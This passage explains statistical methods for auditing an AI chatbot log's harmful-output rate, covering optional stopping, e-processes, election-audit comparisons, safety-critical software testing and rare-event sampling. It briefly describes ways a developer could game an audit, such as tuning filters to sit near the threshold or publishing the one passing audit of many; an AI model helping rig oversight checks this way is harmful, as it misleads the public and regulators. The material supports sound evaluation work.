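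Ordinary significance tests have the same problem. Sanborn and Hills (2014), in *Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*, put the chance of rejecting a true hypothesis at least once at the 5% level at 14% with 5 tests, 32% with 50, and 100% if the testing never ends. If a log's harmful-output rate is exactly at the threshold, the Bayesian auditor's risk of certifying a false claim also approaches 100% as the log grows without limit, because the number of harmful outputs will eventually fall far enough below its expected value by chance.

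### Whether Bayesians can ignore the stopping rule

Many Bayesian statisticians think the rule for when an auditor stops sampling does not matter. Rouder (2014), in *Optional stopping*, quotes Edwards, Lindman and Savage (1963): "the rules governing when data collection stops are irrelevant to data interpretation". In this view, a sample of 4,740 outputs, 1 of them harmful, is the same evidence whether the auditor checked the results once or after every output.

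Rouder tested the idea by simulating experiments in which one of two hypotheses was true. He ran 20,000 for each hypothesis, calculated the posterior odds for each experiment, and grouped the experiments with similar odds. Among those with odds of about 3.5 to 1 for the null hypothesis, 3,072 came from the null and 858 from the alternative, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. He then let each experiment continue until the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis or the sample size reached 25. The distribution of the odds changed a lot, but the odds still matched the actual ratios.

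The same would be true of the audit. If the harm rates of many logs followed the auditor's uniform prior, about 5% of the accepted claims would be false, even if the auditor checked after every output. This is compatible with the 17% risk because the 5% is the share of accepted claims that are false, while the 17% is the chance of acceptance for one particular kind of log. In Rouder's view, critics are wrong to judge a Bayesian method by its behaviour under a hypothetical truth, because the researcher knows the data and not the truth.

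De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, accept Rouder's simulations but question whether they are the right test. Whenever a hypothesis covered a range of values, Rouder drew the true value from the same prior that the researcher used. De Heide and Grünwald repeated this kind of experiment with a common default prior and also found that the odds were accurate. Then they fixed the true value. In their example, a new fertiliser raises the average height of wheat from 100 cm to 130 cm. The posterior odds were slightly off with a fixed sample size, and much too high on average when the researcher could stop early. The 2020 published version has a milder title, *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*.

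De Heide and Grünwald mainly argue that people often choose default priors for convenience and don't believe them. The prior in their example gives a new fertiliser a more than 1 in 20 chance of making two-metre corn grow to eight metres or more. The uniform prior is just as strange for a harm rate, since it gives a 50% chance that most of a chatbot's outputs are harmful. They agree that someone who believes their prior enough to accept bets based on it can ignore the stopping rule, but an auditor with a uniform prior would hardly accept those bets.

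Rouder also recognises that the method can fail if the hypotheses are wrong. In one of his simulations, the true effect was zero, but the researcher compared only a small positive effect with a small negative one. By sampling until the odds favoured the positive effect by 10 to 1, the researcher became twice as likely to end with those odds as with 10 to 1 odds for the negative effect. Rouder replies that posterior odds between two badly wrong models are uninformative, whatever rule the researcher uses to stop sampling.

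De Heide and Grünwald's test seems more relevant to an audit of an AI developer. A published verdict is also for readers with different priors, and the developer can influence the true rate. It might, for instance, loosen its safety filters until its own measurements are close to the threshold. Rates would then cluster where the miscertification risk is highest, and a low average risk over the prior would not protect anyone. An auditor who only wants to form a personal opinion about one log can still follow Rouder.

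### A likelihood-ratio test

An auditor who uses a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the sample is under two rates, can check after every output without increasing the worst-case risk. Suppose the auditor compares a rate of 0.05% with the threshold of 0.1%. The ratio starts at 1. Each harmless output multiplies it by 0.9995/0.999, or about 1.0005, and each harmful output multiplies it by 0.0005/0.001, or 0.5. The auditor accepts the claim when the ratio reaches 20.

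If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, the ratio is equally likely to gain or lose in the sense of a fair bet, because its expected value after the next output equals its present value:

0.999 × (0.9995/0.999) + 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.9995 + 0.0005 = 1.

At any higher rate, the expected multiplier is below 1. So if the claim is false, the expected value of the ratio cannot exceed 1, whatever rule the auditor uses to decide when to stop. For example, the auditor might stop when the ratio reaches 20 or the budget runs out. If the chance of reaching 20 were more than 1 in 20, those cases alone would bring the expected value above 1. The chance is therefore at most 5%, even if the auditor checks after every output and has an unlimited budget. In general, the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α, a result known as Ville's inequality.

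When the true harmful-output rate is just over 0.1%, the risk of certifying a false claim is almost exactly 5%. The risk falls to about 0.8% at a true rate of 0.12% and below 0.1% at a true rate of 0.15%.

The auditor accepts when the ratio reaches 20. This takes about 5,990 outputs if none are harmful, and each harmful output adds about 1,390 more. With 4 harmful outputs, the auditor accepts after about 11,530 outputs, compared with 9,150 under the uniform prior. If the true rate is 0.05%, the test takes about 19,500 outputs on average.

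This test is also a Bayesian audit. If an auditor assigns a prior probability of one half to each of two rates, 0.05% and 0.1%, the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 20 then corresponds to an upset probability of 1/21, or 4.76%, the same value that Huang and colleagues' formula gives.

Like BRAVO, the test can perform poorly when the true rate lies between the two rates it compares. If the true rate is above about 0.072%, the ratio tends to fall even when the claim is true. At 0.08%, about 60% of audits would never accept the claim, even with unlimited sampling.

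The auditor can avoid this by averaging the ratios for many rates below the threshold. Each ratio has an expected value of at most 1 when the claim is false, so their average does too, and Ville's inequality still applies. Huang and colleagues proved that an election-audit method of this kind, KMart, is equivalent to a Bayesian audit with Vora's type of prior if the auditor puts each ballot back before drawing the next.

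The table compares how many outputs each method needs when the threshold is 0.1%. The figures are direct calculations that assume harmful outputs turn up at exactly the true rate.

| True rate | Uniform prior, 5% upset limit | Likelihood ratio for 0.05% | Average over rates from 0 to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12,000 | 19,500 | 26,500 |
| 0.07% | 30,000 | 200,000 | 90,000 |
| 0.08% | 70,000 | Usually never accepts | 230,000 |

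Only the two methods based on likelihood ratios keep the risk below 5% with unlimited checks, and the table shows that this guarantee can double or triple the work. If the auditor has a fixed budget and plans only a few checks, lowering the upset limit probably takes less work. The likelihood ratio is more useful when nobody knows how long the audit will last, since the auditor can stop for lack of money and later continue from the same ratio.

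### Anytime-valid tests of AI systems

A test is anytime-valid if its error guarantee holds no matter when the user stops. Several papers from 2026 apply such tests to AI. Most use e-processes, of which the likelihood ratio above is a simple example. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* defines an e-process as having an expected value of at most 1 under the hypothesis it tests, for every stopping rule.

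With that paper's method, an auditor can look for failures and certify their absence at the same time. The auditor maintains one e-process against the hypothesis that the model performs well enough on every sizeable group of inputs, and another against the hypothesis that the auditor's strategy will eventually find a group on which the model does not. The auditor stops when either e-process reaches 1/α. At most one of the hypotheses can be true, so the chance of wrongly rejecting either stays below α without a correction for running two tests.

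An auditor of a harm rate could use the same idea to reject claims as well as accept them. The auditor would also calculate a likelihood ratio for a rate of 0.2% against 0.1%, and reject the claim if the ratio reached 20. A sample of 20,000 outputs, 40 of them harmful, would give a ratio of over 2,000. Only one of the two verdicts can be wrong for any given claim, so the chance of a wrong verdict would still be at most 5%.

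*Adaptive auditing* proves that no valid test can certify a good model with probability greater than α before the auditor has used up a budget fixed in advance, because an auditor who keeps choosing new inputs might still find a failure later. This limit does not apply to a random sample from a fixed log, because the log's harm rate stays the same whatever the auditor does next.

The auditor can also adjust the alternative rate as the audit goes on. *Adaptive auditing* includes a version that re-estimates this rate after each result, using only earlier results. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses e-processes to decide when a model has generated enough responses to a prompt for one answer to count as dominant. Its theorem limits the chance of ever certifying an answer that is not dominant. The test can use past responses and another model's scores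 in almost any way to choose each bet, as long as it does so before seeing the next response. Bad scores can slow the test but cannot invalidate it. A harm auditor could therefore use the developer's claimed rate as the alternative in the likelihood ratio, and the risk of accepting a false claim would stay below 5% even if the claimed rate were wrong.

An auditor may also want an estimate that stays valid throughout the audit. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to calculate confidence intervals for a model's performance while the evaluator chooses which examples to label, with help from predicted scores. The labels can come from people or from another model.

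Some anytime-valid methods are impractical at low harm rates. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) tests whether a model's chance of answering a given question wrongly is below a limit. At the 40% limit used in the experiments, the paper's formula requires at least 17 samples to certify a question, yet the paper reports an average of 9.3 for easy questions. The formula relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the low variance of rare events. At a limit of 0.1%, it would require about 3.4 million outputs with none harmful, compared with 5,990 for the likelihood ratio.

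An anytime-valid test can also end without a decision. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tests whether a provider secretly sends some requests to a different model from the one it advertises. When the provider diverted 30% of requests, an e-process needed about 28 queries on average to detect a model of another size from the same family, and about 68 to detect a distinct model. In the hardest case, where the two models behaved very similarly, it did not reach a decision within the 200-query limit, an outcome equivalent to "not certified" in a harm audit.

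E-processes can also be used for monitoring after a claim is accepted. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers a team that releases changes to an AI product on the basis of offline tests, then checks the test results against real outcomes for a share of those changes. An e-process, updated after each check, raises an alarm if the tests stop predicting the outcomes. The limit on false alarms holds however small the share is, and a larger share mainly makes detection faster. In the paper's simulation, 2.5% of runs raised a false alarm, within the 5% limit. An auditor could monitor a developer's log in the same way by labelling a small random sample of new outputs every day.

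## Simulation studies of the audit and its rivals

In simulations, a Bayesian audit's miscertification risk can exceed its upset limit. With a 5% limit, the audit accepted the wrong winner in 7.5% of trials in one simulated election and in about a quarter of trials in another. An auditor can reduce the risk by lowering the limit, but then has to read more ballots.

### The first experiments

Rivest and Shen simulated an election with 10,000 ballots in which the scanner misread two votes, turning a 5,001 to 4,999 defeat into a 5,001 to 4,999 win. They ran 1,000 comparison audits, in which the auditor checks each ballot against the scanner's record of it. With a uniform prior, the audits accepted the wrong winner 3.7% of the time at a 1% upset limit, 7.5% at a 5% limit and 10.3% at a 10% limit. Several other elections gave similar results. Rivest and Shen conjectured that the risk never exceeds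 some small constant times the limit.

A two-vote margin mostly shows a comparison audit turning into a full count, so it is a less severe test than it sounds. Direct calculation shows that an auditor who finds no misread ballots in this election has to read 70% to 75% of all ballots before the upset probability falls below 5%. The chance that both misread ballots are still unread at that point is between 6% and 9%, which fits the 7.5% in the simulation.

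An auditor who ignores the scanner's records can stop much sooner. Rivest and Shen simulated 100 such audits of a 2011 water district election in Monterey, which the winner took by 1,353 votes to 755. With a 10% limit, the audits needed 23 ballots on average, and half needed 11 or fewer. Stark's risk-limiting audit of the same contest had needed 89, though the expected number was 58. But the simulated audits needed fewer ballots partly because they took more risk. With a uniform prior and a check after every ballot, a 10% limit allows the auditor to accept after three ballots if all three are for the reported winner. In a tied election that happens one time in eight, so the risk is already above 10% after three ballots.

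The other efficiency results share the weakness of comparing methods with different guarantees. In simulated elections with a 5% margin, the Bayesian comparison audit read 203 ballots on average, and an older risk-limiting method read 1,889. Both used a 1% limit, but the Bayesian audit applied it to the upset probability and the older method applied it to the worst-case risk. Rivest and Shen warned that the two methods solve "somewhat different problems".

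The simulations also included a panel of sceptical auditors, one for each candidate. Each auditor's prior contains one imaginary ballot for that candidate and none for anyone else, and the audit ends only when all the auditors accept the result. At a 5% limit, the panel cut miscertification in the two-vote election from 7.5% to 4.2%. In the elections with a 5% margin, it raised the average sample from 203 ballots to 274. A panel would be almost useless for auditing a harm rate. The sceptic's prior would contain one imaginary harmful output, while the uniform prior contains one harmful and one harmless output, and one extra output makes almost no difference in a sample of 10,000.

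### A tie among 100,000 votes

Vora's *Risk-Limiting Bayesian Polling Audits for Two Candidate Elections* tested an audit that does not use the scanner's records. The simulated election was a 100,000-vote tie, the worst case for the audit. The auditor used the Jeffreys prior and checked the upset probability at nine sample sizes, doubling from 200 ballots to 51,200. Vora ran 1,000 audits at each limit with thresholds calculated in advance, and compared the results with those of 10,000 audits Rivest had run with his own software.

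| Upset limit | Wrong acceptances, Vora | Wrong acceptances, Rivest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41.6% | 41.7% |
| 5% | 23.6% | 25.3% |
| 1% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 0.5% | 2.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.8% |

The differences between the two columns are small enough to be due to chance. In both, the risk is four to eight times the limit with only nine checks. According to Vora, unpublished simulations with more frequent checks gave even higher risks.

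Tightening the audit's limit or changing its prior can repair it, but either change makes a true winner less likely to pass the first check. In Vora's figures, the ordinary audit with a 5% limit accepts at that check if at least 112 of the 200 ballots are for the reported winner. Tightening the limit to 0.5% raises the minimum to 119, while keeping the 5% limit but switching to Vora's risk-limiting prior raises it to 122. By direct calculation, a candidate who really has 60% of the votes would pass the first check about 89% of the time with the ordinary audit, 59% with the tighter limit and 41% with the risk-limiting prior.

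The risk-limiting prior is stricter than necessary for an auditor who plans only nine checks, because it protects against any number of them. It requires more votes than the 0.5% limit at all nine sample sizes, so its true risk must be lower than the roughly 3% that Vora and Rivest found for that limit.

### The dispute over average risk

In *Bayesian Audits Are Average But Risk-Limiting Audits are Above Average*, Glazer, Spertus and Stark (2020) used simulations based on several real contests to argue against Bayesian audits. They object that the upset probability "does not exist unless one invents a prior probability distribution" for the votes, and that a Bayesian audit limits only an average risk. They especially criticize priors that treat all candidates alike, which can make the upset probability much too low.

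Rivest and Shen had partly anticipated this objection by choosing a pessimistic prior, and called their auditors "skeptical Bayesians". They also suspected that their audits would differ little in practice from risk-limiting audits. Vora's results count against this defence, because an audit using the Jeffreys prior, which favours neither candidate, still accepted the reported outcome in a quarter of the ties.

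It is better to calibrate the audit by tightening the upset limit until the worst-case risk is acceptable. Huang and colleagues, including Stark and Rivest, tested this approach. They concluded that the differences between calibrated Bayesian audits and many other methods are technical details, such as the choice of tuning parameters, although the upset probability itself remains "fundamentally different from risk". This seems to settle most of the practical dispute. After calibration, a poor prior can make the audit sample more ballots than necessary but can't raise the risk above the acceptable level. However, the upset limit can be much lower than the risk it corresponds to, so an auditor who wants a 5% risk may have to keep sampling until the upset probability falls to 0.2%.

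### Comparing methods at equal risk

Huang and colleagues calibrated every method to a maximum risk of 5% before comparing sample sizes. They calculated the results exactly instead of simulating them, for elections with 20,000 ballots and a full hand count after 2,000 had been sampled. Of the methods in the table, BRAVO needs an assumed share for the winner, and ClipAudit divides the winner's lead in the sample by the square root of the sample size.

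| Calibrated method | Accepted within 2,000 ballots, true share 52% | Average ballots, 52% | 55% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 35% | 1,623 | 637 | 172 | 46 |
| Bayesian, 100 imaginary ballots each | 48% | 1,551 | 616 | 232 | 97 |
| Bayesian, 500 imaginary ballots each | 53% | 1,582 | 709 | 318 | 149 |
| BRAVO, assuming 55% | 37% | 1,549 | 562 | 196 | 85 |
| BRAVO, assuming 70% | 9% | 1,828 | 1,592 | 530 | 37 |
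| ClipAudit | 33% | 1,630 | 639 | 169 | 45 |

No method is best at every margin. BRAVO does best when its assumed share is about right, but does very badly when it assumes a landslide in a close race. For auditors who don't know the margin, Huang and colleagues recommend ClipAudit or the calibrated Bayesian audit with a uniform prior.

The uniform prior needs such a strict upset limit because it lets the auditor stop very early. When Huang and colleagues forbade acceptance before 300 ballots, the limit could rise from 0.2% to 0.6%, and the chance of accepting a winner with 52% of the vote rose from 35% to 45%. In a landslide, though, the auditor had to read 300 ballots when 46 would have been enough.

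Their averages leave out the full hand count that follows when an audit reaches 2,000 ballots without accepting. They rated the prior with 500 imaginary ballots for each candidate as consistently poor. But if we add the remaining 18,000 ballots for every audit that fails to accept, audits using that prior examine about 10,000 ballots on average at a true share of 52%, compared with about 13,300 for the uniform prior. An auditor of an AI log cannot fall back on a full count, so the chance of acceptance within the budget may matter more than the average sample size.

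### The cost of calibration for a harm rate

All these elections have vote shares near one half, so their numbers do not apply directly to a harm rate of 0.1% or less, but the same trade-off appears there. The next table assumes a threshold of 0.1%, a uniform prior and at most 20,000 labels. The risk is calculated for a log just over the threshold, and the last two columns for a log with a true rate of 0.05%. All figures are calculated directly with the Poisson approximation.

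| When the auditor checks | Upset limit | Risk | True claim accepted | Average labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every output | 5% | 17% | 89% | 9,300 |
| After every output | 1.3% | 5% | 70% | 13,500 |
| Once, at the end | 5% | 4% | 79% | 20,000 |

To calibrate the audit that checks after every output, the auditor must lower the upset limit to about 1.3%. The auditor then labels about 45% more outputs on average, and an honest developer's chance of acceptance falls from 89% to 70%. That chance is higher if the auditor checks only once, but the auditor then always uses the whole budget. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in elections, where larger batches raised both the chance of acceptance and the average sample size.

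Calibration lowers the limit less here than in the elections, where it had to fall to 0.2%. With a uniform prior and a 5% limit, an election auditor can accept after only four ballots, and the sample can then grow 500-fold to 2,000. An auditor of a harm rate cannot accept before about 3,000 outputs, so the sample grows less than sevenfold within the budget, and a false claim has fewer chances to pass by luck. A larger budget would require a stricter limit.

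The symmetric priors used in election audits work badly for auditing harmful-output rates. A prior equivalent to 100 imaginary ballots for each candidate improved the audit of close elections. With a prior of 100 imaginary harmful outputs and 100 harmless ones, an auditor would have to label about 117,000 real outputs, and find none harmful, before accepting that the harmful-output rate is below 0.1%.

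### Sequential tests on language-model benchmarks

Experiments on language models have tested the related question of how many answers an evaluator must label to estimate a model's score. *CELEUS* uses a smaller model to predict scores, and selects the answers with the most uncertain predictions more often for labelling. The evaluator stops when a 95% confidence interval is no more than 5 percentage points wide. On three benchmarks with between 68,000 and 128,000 questions, this method took 54% to 62% fewer labels than a standard e-process with uniform sampling. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the median number of labels fell from 8,144 to 3,242.

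Much of the saving did not depend on the smaller model. A version of the method with uniform sampling and no predictions still used 37% to 46% fewer labels than the standard e-process.

Using the same data to guide sampling and to calculate the interval can make the interval miss the true score too often. On simulated data, intervals from Cer-Eval, an earlier method that regroups the questions as labels come in, missed the true score 16.1% of the time, although they should have missed at most 5%. The new method's intervals missed 2.1% of the time. On the three benchmarks they missed in at most 1.3% of runs, so they were probably wider than necessary.

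One experiment came closer to measuring harm. The evaluators had a model continue 99,442 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection designed to test for toxic text. An automatic classifier scored the results from 0 to 1, and the average score was 0.047. The new method needed a median of 529 labels to reach the target width, 29% fewer than the 745.5 needed by the standard e-process. Without the smaller model's predictions, the new method needed 765, slightly more than the standard e-process.

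The 29% figure may make the method look better than it is. It comes from ten runs, and the evaluators chose one of the method's settings by trying several values on the same prompts. The classifier also scored each prompt together with its continuation, so a toxic prompt could raise the score of a harmless reply. Most importantly, an interval 5 percentage points wide around 4.7% is far too wide to check a rate against a threshold of 0.1%.

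*CELEUS* widens its intervals to cover the difference between the benchmark and the wider population of possible questions. With 99,442 prompts, this adds nearly half a percentage point on each side, several times the threshold in the example. A harm audit doesn't need this correction if its claim concerns only the outputs in the log.

Hsu and Shekhar's *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives weaker support for targeted sampling. They simulated models answering 500 benchmark questions and used earlier models' results to predict which questions would be most informative. No sampling rule was best in every setting, and uniform sampling was often competitive. In one test, the simulated model answered nearly all the questions correctly, which resembles a log with few harmful outputs. One of their two methods then needed far more questions with targeted sampling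 than with uniform sampling, even though it was given the true chance of a correct answer to each question. When some questions have only a tiny chance of selection, the method has to make very cautious bets, so evidence builds up slowly.

Hsu and Shekhar describe their coverage as consistent with the intended 95%, but the number of runs was small, with 16 per setting in the tests where the methods had to rely on predictions. A method whose intervals missed 10% of the time would have about a 19% chance of not missing in 16 runs.

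They also note that the version they ran is not always a valid confidence sequence, because it tests only a grid of possible scores. Their grids had 200 or 400 values between 0 and 100%, so neighbouring values were at least a quarter of a percentage point apart. An auditor with a threshold of 0.1% would need a much finer grid, or could test the threshold itself.

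## Rare harms, clustered harms and changing systems

When harmful outputs are rare, an auditor may label thousands of outputs without finding one. The strength of this evidence depends on the prior and on how the auditor drew the sample, and even a very large sample is weak evidence about next month's model.

### Samples with no harmful outputs

Suppose 0.2% of the outputs in a log are harmful, twice the threshold of 0.1%. A sample of 50 outputs will contain no harmful ones about 90% of the time. If the auditor then simulates the rest of the log by resampling those 50, every simulated output is harmless, so the upset probability is zero and the false claim passes. The Haldane prior, which adds no imaginary outputs, gives the same result. With either method, the upset probability is zero whether the auditor has seen one clean output or a million, so it doesn't reflect the amount of evidence.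 Rivest explains that starting a candidate at zero amounts to assuming that the candidate will get no votes.

The uniform prior avoids this by adding one imaginary harmful output. After n clean outputs, the upset probability is (1 − T)^(n + 1), where T is the threshold. At a threshold of 0.1%, it falls below 5% after 2,994 clean outputs. The Jeffreys prior adds half an imaginary harmful output and needs about 1,920 clean outputs. Halving the threshold roughly doubles the number of labels needed. The figures in the table are direct calculations for a 5% limit, rounded below the first row. The last column assumes 30 seconds per label.

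| Threshold | Clean outputs needed, uniform prior | Clean outputs needed, Jeffreys prior | Labelling time, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,994 | 1,920 | 25 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 19,200 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 192,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1.92 million | 25,000 hours |

The work in the last row would take one person about 12 years full-time. Even that is a best case, because many logs that meet the threshold will not produce a clean sample. At a threshold of 0.1%, a sample of 2,994 outputs will be clean only 22% of the time if the log's true rate is 0.05%, and about 74% of the time if it is 0.01%. If the sample is not clean, the auditor has to extend it.

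Priors that are neutral between two election candidates heavily disfavor the developer's claim here. The uniform prior gives only a 0.1% probability to a claim that the harmful-output rate is at most 0.1%, and the Jeffreys prior gives it about 2%.

A large change in the claim's initial probability can have only a modest effect on the number of clean outputs needed. The Jeffreys prior makes the claim twenty times more probable at the start than the uniform prior does, but still needs about two-thirds as many clean outputs. An auditor who starts at even odds, with a prior equivalent to 1 imaginary harmful output and 693 harmless ones, needs about 2,300. Most of the uniform prior's initial doubt concerns very high rates, which a few dozen clean outputs rule out. The remaining outputs are needed to rule out rates just above the threshold, and an auditor needs strong prior beliefs to do without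 them.

### Lessons from reactors and aircraft

Engineers who certify safety-critical software have faced the same problem for decades. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a nuclear reactor whose software had to shut it down safely when sensors detected trouble. The design allowed at most one failure in 1,000 such demands. The utility offered to run 5,000 simulated demands without a failure, slightly more than the 4,603 that give 99% confidence. With a uniform prior, the number is 4,602, which comes from the same calculation as the audit's with an upset limit of 1%.

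Littlewood and Wright asked how much testing to require after a system fails. Their rule counts all the demands so far, including any failures, and raises the total needed after each failure. Fixing the fault and repeating the original test would ignore both the earlier successes and the failure, and a system that repeats the same test often enough will eventually pass even if nobody fixes anything. Under their rule, one failure raises the total from 4,602 demands to 6,635, two raise it to 8,402 and three to 10,041. If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the repaired system must complete another 5,635 without failing. This second test is shorter than the original only if the first failure came after demand 2,033.

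An AI developer could exploit repeated tests by commissioning a new audit every month and publishing the one it passes. If each audit has a 5% chance of accepting a log just over the threshold, the chance that at least one of ten will do so is about 40%. Carrying the counts forward from one audit to the next makes this harder, but repeated checks still raise the chance of a wrong pass. By direct calculation, if fixes don't improve a system that fails on average once in 1,000 demands, it would pass one of Littlewood and Wright's first three tests about 2% of the time, twice the intended 1%.

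Littlewood and Wright also criticise the form of the claim, because someone can be 99% sure that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 without knowing how likely the system is to get through a year without failing. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next m outputs are all harmless after n harmless ones is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 2,994 harmless outputs, the next 2,994 have a 50% chance of all being harmless, but the next million have only a 0.3% chance.

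Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same even odds for software that runs continuously. If it has run for 1,000 hours without failing and the assessor has no other information, it has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. An assessor who needs a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand must therefore believe before testing that the software is that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a developer's track record could justify such a belief. If an assessor starts with no opinion and all of a developer's first n products met a target, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten successful models.

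The aircraft figures are much more extreme. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A test of 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years on average to produce a single failure. Extrapolating from the bugs that testers had already fixed didn't help much. For one program, the trend implied that testers would have to fix 23 bugs before it was reliable enough, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

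A popular chatbot may produce a billion outputs within days, so its log could contain thousands of examples of a one-in-a-million harm, but somebody has to find them. Butler and Finelli described a milder form of this problem, which is that checking a program's answer often takes much longer than producing it. The obstacle for aircraft software was mainly a shortage of operating time, whereas for a chatbot it is the cost of accurate labels, which could fall a great deal if an automatic labeller were good enough.

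### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor use prior beliefs without inventing a complete prior. The assessor states only what they can justify, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below this goal". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that least supports the claim being assessed.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied this method to fatal accidents. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. An earlier RAND Corporation study had calculated that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues assumed that the manufacturer aimed for a rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers.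 The car needed 69 million miles if the assessor was already 90% confident that it met this goal, and 476 million if the assessor was only 10% confident.

The calculation is simple for a clean sample. Call the goal g and the assessor's prior confidence in it c. The least favourable prior puts probability c on a rate of exactly g, and the rest on a rate just above the threshold T. After n clean outputs, the upset probability is

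(1 − c)(1 − T)^n / [c(1 − g)^n + (1 − c)(1 − T)^n].

For an AI log with a threshold of 0.1% and a goal of 0.01%, an auditor who starts out 90% confident that the developer met the goal needs about 830 clean outputs. One who is 50% confident needs about 3,270, and one who is 10% confident needs about 5,710. The auditor who is 90% confident therefore needs over 2,000 fewer labels than a uniform prior requires, but would need other evidence to justify that confidence. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest simulations, or verification of a separate safety system that is simpler than the main software. For a language model, the equivalents would be tests before release and earlier audits.

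If the sample contains a harmful output, the auditor needs many more outputs to support the goal. The auditor also has to state a lowest plausible rate, because the least favourable prior now moves the optimistic part of the belief from the goal down to that rate, where any harmful output would be very surprising. By direct calculation, an auditor with 90% confidence in the goal would need about 7,660 outputs after finding one harmful one if the lowest plausible rate is one in a million, and about 14,560 if it is one in a billion. The same auditor would need 830 with a clean sample, and a uniform prior would require 4,740 after one harmful output. The method works well for clean samples, but harmful outputs are a normal finding in a large chatbot log, and the uniform prior handles them better.

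Zhao and colleagues also point out that no test, however long, can support a claim stricter than the goal. An auditor whose only stated belief concerns a rate of 0.01% could never certify a rate of 0.005%, because the least favourable prior puts no probability on the rates between zero and 0.01% that a clean sample would favour.

Using a two-point prior does not require the assessor to believe that the rate must have one of two exact values. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), which calls such priors "degenerate", explains that the assessor's beliefs are the stated constraints and that the two-point prior is only the worst case that satisfies them. As the assessor adds constraints, the results approach those of ordinary Bayesian inference.

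### Sampling where a classifier sees risk

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes grouping comments by classifier score, having people label a random sample from each group, and combining the group rates. A bad classifier makes the estimate less efficient but cannot bias it, because people assign the final labels.

But every output needs some chance of selection. To ensure this at Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues add a small constant to every risk score and give content without a score a typical one. They also track the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted draws that would give the same precision, because very uneven weights can cancel the benefit of sampling by risk score.

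If an auditor uses one-sixth of the labels on the highest-scoring, riskiest 1% of a log, each labelled output from the other 99% represents about 20 times as many outputs as one from the top 1%. A single harmful output found in the other 99% can therefore move the estimate as much as 20 found in the top 1%.

A classifier helps much less with a clean sample, unless the auditor makes an assumption about how many harmful outputs the classifier misses. Even if the riskiest 1% of outputs contained no harm, the other 99% could still contain enough harmful outputs to reach a threshold of 0.1%, and ruling that out would take nearly 3,000 labels. If the auditor assumes that at least 80% of harmful outputs fall in the riskiest 1%, then at least 8% of that group would be harmful in a log at the threshold, so 36 clean outputs from it would be enough.

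Almost all of that reduction in sample size depends on the assumption about what share of harmful outputs falls in the riskiest 1%. If the share were only a tenth, 36 outputs sampled from that group would all be clean about 70% of the time, even with the log's harmful-output rate at the threshold. To check the assumption, the auditor would have to find harmful outputs that the classifier missed. These are scattered among the low-scoring outputs, so finding them would take about as much reviewing as the plain sample that the classifier was supposed to replace.

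### Estimating rare behaviour from the model

Researchers with access to the model can generate new outputs instead of searching the log. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Many requests therefore have a small chance of producing a harmful answer, which a single test would almost certainly miss.

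Angell and colleagues estimated such chances with fewer attempts by altering the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version. They sampled answers from the unsafe version, then weighted each by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the unsafe one. This technique, importance sampling, matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

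Importance sampling can fail much as resampling a clean sample does. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the unsafe version of the model may rarely produce some kind of harm that the original does produce. The few examples that appear then get enormous weights, and the estimate becomes unstable or collapses. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It reports that, for the rarest outputs, a method that searches for triggering inputs often finds none and so estimates the probability as zero. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished answers that look likely to become harmful.

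These methods estimate the risk of chosen prompts, while the harm rate in a log also depends on how often users send each prompt. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An auditor estimating a log's harm rate this way would need a random sample of real prompts and access to the model's internals.

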